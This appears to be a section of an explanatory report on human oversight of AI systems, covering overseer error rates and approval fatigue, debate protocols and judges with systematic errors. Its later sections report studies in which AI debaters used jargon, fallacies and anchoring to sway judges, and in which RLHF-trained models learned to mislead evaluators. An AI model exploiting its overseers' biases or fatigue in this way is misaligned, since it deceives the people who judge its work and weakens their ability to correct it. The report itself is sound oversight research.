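A human overseer is a channel that turns an agent's request into a verdict, and several recent studies have measured its error rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a file for an outside auditor contained raw data that the user had said not to send. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

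| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's restriction and full history | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When people had more information, they clearly approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and rejected slightly more harmless ones.

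We can apply these rates to the off-switch example, where a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20. A robot that is 80% sure of its plan gets 4 on average by acting, 5.1 by waiting for reviewers who see the short description, and 5.9 by waiting for reviewers who see the consequence. A robot that is 95% sure gets 8.5 by acting, 8.2 by waiting for the first group, and 7.9 by waiting for the second. The better-informed reviewers are worse for the confident robot because they stop more good plans. Real reviewers may also miss more unsafe requests than these volunteers did, since few of the requests they see are unsafe.

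In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading private messages. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. A second group was asked about only ten actions, because a model allowed the others automatically, and approved 46% of the seven. A third group set their own rules first, then saw about 11 requests on average and approved 67% of those that went beyond the instructions.

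Fewer requests didn't make people more careful in this study. But the groups differed in other ways, and the third group saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case. Eighteen quick decisions are also too few to reveal much fatigue.

People can also be confident without having checked the right thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure but often missed other faults while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the fault. Asking such overseers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to estimate their error rate.

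Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they supervised an agent, mainly because they often stopped it when it did something unexpected. It also reports that people missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen.

### When asking more often makes things worse

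So far, we have treated the overseer's errors as independent across requests. But people may check less carefully as requests pile up. The errors then depend on how many requests came before, and are more often wrong approvals than wrong refusals, so they act more like a bias than like noise.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code became 22% less frequent. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds a roughly steady rise in approvals, but no sign that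 the language of reviewers' comments got worse.

Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping checks when short of time. Some people turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and users had done this in 80 of them. Leaving the requests on could mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation also erodes the skills and awareness people need to step in when it fails.

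If an overseer's error rate is fixed, asking about more actions can't reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the 50 that look riskiest include eight of the ten. An overseer who misses 10% of dangerous requests, however many requests there are, catches 7.2 dangerous actions on average if the agent asks about those 50, and 9 if it asks about all 200.

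Now suppose the miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points with each request that day, reaching 10% with 50 requests and 40% with 200. The overseer still catches 7.2 dangerous actions if the agent asks about 50, but only 6 if it asks about all 200. Each extra request may reveal a dangerous action, but it also makes the overseer slightly worse at judging the others. After 50 requests, another is worthwhile only if the action has at least a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, and the remaining 150 actions average 1.3%.

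In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. A language model scored the risk of each action and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a certain number of requests, then lost two percentage points of accuracy with each further request until it reached 20%.

| Requests before accuracy falls | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
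|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the overseer did worse than using the best threshold in all three cases. This result follows from the assumed decline in accuracy, and Turan presents it as a reason to measure that decline in real people. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the best shares to send are a poor guide to ordinary work, where most actions are harmless.

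An AI system could track the overseer's workload and save requests for when they are most useful. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained such a system with simulated experts. In one of their examples, the expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% during a short warm-up and then falls towards 70%. The system classified images more accurately than methods that treated human accuracy as constant. The paper also cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual number.

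An agent that asks too rarely can also waste its overseer's time. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people who discovered an agent's mistake late typically went back through its whole history from the beginning. The best time for the next request therefore depends on how accurate the agent is, how long each check takes and how much work a late discovery would waste.

The Oversight Game could include the overseer's fatigue by counting past requests as part of the current situation. If the players had identical payoffs, the local alignment theorem would still hold, because any harm from tiring the overseer would also lower the agent's payoff. The agent would then have a reason to ask less often, provided it knew how quickly the overseer tired. The safety theorem's conditions would be harder to meet, because the overseer's corrections would have to remain perfectly safe after any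 number of requests.

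## Debate before a judge with systematic errors

An overseer with hundreds of requests a day can't study each one closely, and some of an AI system's work may be too complex for any person to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way around these problems. Two AI systems argue about an answer until they have narrowed their disagreement to one small question, which a human judge settles.

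*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program and claims that it works. The other says that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that relies on an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's servers run a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

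The judge's verdict decides who wins, so debate is a zero-sum game. Training rewards each system for winning, in the hope that honest argument is the equilibrium.

### The last question

Suppose a claim is true exactly when all of its parts are true, and each part breaks down in the same way until the parts are simple enough for a person to judge. A proponent defends the claim, and a skeptic chooses which part to challenge at each level. If the judge is perfect, the proponent of a true claim wins whichever parts the skeptic chooses. If the claim is false, every level has a false part to choose, so a skeptic who can always find it wins by ending the debate on a false statement, which the judge rejects.

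The judge's accuracy matters at the last question. If the judge errs at random with probability e, the proponent wins with probability 1 − e when defending a true claim and e when defending a false one. True claims remain the better choice as long as e is below one-half, although their advantage in win probability shrinks to 1 − 2e.

Systematic errors do much more damage than random ones. Suppose a true claim rests on 1,000 final questions and the judge gets 1% of them wrong. If the errors are random each time, a dishonest skeptic wins 1% of the time. If the judge is always wrong about the same ten questions, a skeptic who knows which ones they are can steer the debate to one of them and win every time. A dishonest proponent can also win by resting a false claim on something the judge wrongly believes.

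The general bound for zero-sum games limits the honest side's loss to an amount proportional to the error rate, but only if the opponent can't influence that rate. In this kind of debate the opponent can influence it, much as a chess engine can lead a weak player into positions the player misjudges.

### More judges

Adding judges works well against noise. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. But if they all hold the same wrong beliefs on 30% of the questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

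Most panels fall in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models this by letting the share of judges who would answer correctly vary from question to question. The more this share varies, the more correlated the judges' errors are. The next table applies this model to judges who are each right 70% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | One judge | Eleven judges | Unlimited judges |
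|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 76% | 77% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model predicted the accuracy of panels of AI judges to within two percentage points. Such panels are often only slightly more accurate than the best single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel of small language models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

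### Letting the skeptic overturn some answers

In May 2025, Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed changing the debate rules to handle a judge with systematic errors in unknown places. The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The skeptic may replace the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction.

This protects against false claims because the skeptic can choose exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and correct the answers, so the debate proceeds as if the judge were perfect. But a dishonest skeptic can use the same power against a true claim, so the proponent needs an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the proponent wins in equilibrium exactly when such an argument exists.

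Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so the skeptic can overturn ten answers. An argument that needs 20 answers to be "yes" fails, because the skeptic only has to overturn one. An argument that needs a majority of 41 answers to be "yes" survives if all 41 are, because the skeptic would have to overturn 21. The rule protects against false claims, but it therefore also rejects some true ones.

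A complete list of overturned answers would usually be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of the skeptic instead. The protocol queries the copy on whether it would overturn the answer to each question that comes up, and resets it every time so that it can't adapt. It also tests the copy on randomly drawn questions to check that it doesn't object too often. But the skeptic has to work out a good policy before the debate starts, which is difficult. Irving was unsure what would happen if the debaters had limited computing power.

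A more basic problem is deciding which questions ε refers to. Suppose people normally face a million questions, all equally common, and the judge is wrong about 10,000 of them. The error rate is 1%, but if the debaters steer towards those 10,000 questions, the judge could be wrong in every debate.

If the protocol measures ε against ordinary questions, the skeptic can overturn the answers to all 10,000. False claims that depend on those answers will fail, but so will true claims that can't be defended without them. If the protocol measures ε against the questions that debates actually reach, the skeptic can correct only 1% of those answers, which is far too few if most of them are wrong. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters reach, but they still have to assume that the judge answers nearly all of them correctly.

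The first of these problems can arise without steering. One objection in the discussion of the proposal was that the questions relevant to a specialized claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so the skeptic could overturn every answer that matters.

Wei Dai asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers, though developers would also need to know which distribution of questions to sample. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol started rejecting too much useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this method sets ε according to competitiveness, not safety. The resulting ε might be well below the judge's real error rate.

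### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail before a perfect judge. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest proponent can still defend the claim that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. The skeptic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time. The skeptic has to guess which range to challenge at every level and almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor. The proponent's claim about that last number is true, so the judge correctly rules for the proponent.

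Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. The argument that honesty is an equilibrium depended on a skeptic always being able to find the false part.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes this burden. The proponent, now called the prover, still breaks the claim into parts. The skeptic, now called the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then selects a part whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover breaks down that part, and the estimator's earlier probability is compared with its new ones, or with the human's answer in the last round. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error and loses if the prover got the direction wrong.

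In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it will probably pick a range without one. The estimate for that range is only ten percentage points too low, so the prover gains very little. If the prover repeats the trick at the next level, the error falls to about one percentage point.

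Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can break the claim into parts that it can answer and if this breakdown is stable.
- **Soundness:** an honest estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's, even if the breakdown isn't stable.

A breakdown is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most x, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρx. An earlier version of the paper used a different definition, which led to an error in the main theorem.

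For example, suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn this majority, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. If that happens with probability P, the supporting studies must be wrong with an average probability of at least P/4, so ρ is 4. If the claim instead requires ten parts to all be true, any single error overturns it, and ρ is 10.

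The prover loses if it can't find a stable breakdown, even when its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false claim.

### What the proofs assume about people

These proofs treat the human's answers as the truth. If a person firmly believes something false, the prover earns its reward by agreeing.

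Stability limits the damage from noise. Suppose each final answer is wrong with probability e. A claim one level up, worked out from those answers, is then wrong with probability at most ρe, and a claim d levels up with probability at most ρᵈe. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the bound is 64e, so if the judge errs 0.1% of the time, the overall answer is wrong at most 6.4% of the time. For a question that the judge always gets wrong, e is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing.

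*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proponent says which parts of the breakdown are true. The skeptic can either win at once by showing that the breakdown is too unstable or choose a part to debate further. Honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of only on average.

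Suppose the proponent falsely claims that most papers support a conclusion and says that two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the papers it counts as support must then be unsound or fail to support the conclusion, so a skeptic who picks one of them at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. Over three levels like this, the chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so 300 debates expose the lie with 99% probability. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 answers.

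Suppose the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong at random, and a single lost debate is enough to reject a claim. An honest proponent would lose at least one of the 300 debates 95% of the time. If five independent judges voted on each final question, that figure would fall to 0.3%. Five judges with the same false belief wouldn't help, because a dishonest skeptic could steer every debate toward that belief.

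Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. In their view, further progress requires assumptions about how people judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models human error directly, but in a different setting where a person checks a single AI system's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Users of the protocol have to supply both rates.

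In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe enough to do AI research inside a company. They expect random human errors to average out during training, so they require a limit only on systematic errors. Developers could look for these in trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but people may make different errors on other questions. Because the sketch uses a model to simulate the human judges, it also requires a limit on that model's systematic errors.

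The sketch allows for some errors by the system. It assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argues that the system still couldn't make enough harmful moves to cause a disaster before the next round of training. This reasoning fails if a single error could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists systematic human error as an open problem.

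### People who trust the first answer

The order in which people see evidence can create a bias even if they had no opinion beforehand. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they first saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and they knew that it was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research suggestions from the same model.

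After doing the research, people were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. The suggestions didn't help overall. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Both groups would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the people who exchanged the fewest messages with the model did best. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. For example, someone who knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answers on the rest, where it is right 75% of the time, will score 82.5%. That person outscores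 either alone without catching any of the model's errors on questions they can't answer.

### Debates with biased judges

A skeptic could supply the contrary evidence that Recchia's participants failed to find. Two studies with human judges compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often people were right before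 and after.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman: skeptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro: about half with a false belief | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in every row, although its 4.7-point lead over consultancy among the COVID-19 skeptics could be due to chance. Among judges with mainstream views, debate also turned a right answer into a wrong one less often, in 8.6% of sessions compared with 22.9% for consultancy, which uses a single adviser.

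Debate may be less useful in practice than its lead over consultancy suggests, because a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than many AI systems. When their paper appeared, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any such protocol had beaten an adviser that was based on a leading model and could choose its own answer.

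Carro and colleagues also tried combining judges. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the after-debate figure to 65.3%. Group discussion did not make individual judges more accurate, with 63.0% right before it and 62.2% after. The judges' differing beliefs may have made the votes more accurate by making the judges' errors less alike.

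AI judges benefited less consistently from debate, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a judge in the minority gave way 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% when it was wrong. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where a judge in the minority gave way 18.7% of the time when it was right and 25.8% when it was wrong.

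### Debaters who exploit the judge

The debaters in these studies didn't try to exploit particular weaknesses in their judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side does. The study used 68 AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of them, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early framing meant to anchor the judge's opinion, while the facts of the story stayed the same. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

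The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges to confirm any of them separately. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and none away from it. This selection probably makes the measured effect larger than that of a typical trick, but training would also favor tricks that work.

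A debater that can gain 8.6 points from such tricks has a reason to use them whether or not it is telling the truth. In equilibrium both sides might use them, and the effects could cancel out. The tricks would distort the result if they worked better for false claims, or if only one debater had learned them. Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to one side at a time, so their results don't show whether cancellation or distortion is more likely.

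Speaking order had an even larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Alternating the order would be fair to both sides, but average accuracy would be only about 52%. The stories were difficult, since the innocent suspect was the one readers had most often blamed.

Some judges resisted the tricks. The 30% who could tell which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among the judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Judges who were better at the task may have paid more attention to physical evidence, so telling others to focus on it might help less than this gap suggests.

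### Training against human ratings

Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use the tricks. Training could produce similar behavior without instruction, because it reinforces whatever has won. Over 10,000 debates, chance would typically move a debater's win rate by about half a percentage point, so a trick that raised it by 8.6 points would stand out.

There is evidence that training can teach such tricks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximize a reward based on people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them of wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers rewarded other models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. These models were right more often, but people's approval rose only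 slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were less convincing, and evaluators more often said they were unsure.

In principle, an opposing debater can expose this kind of persuasion, but that debater is also training to win over the same judge. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained with a standard method based on AI feedback.
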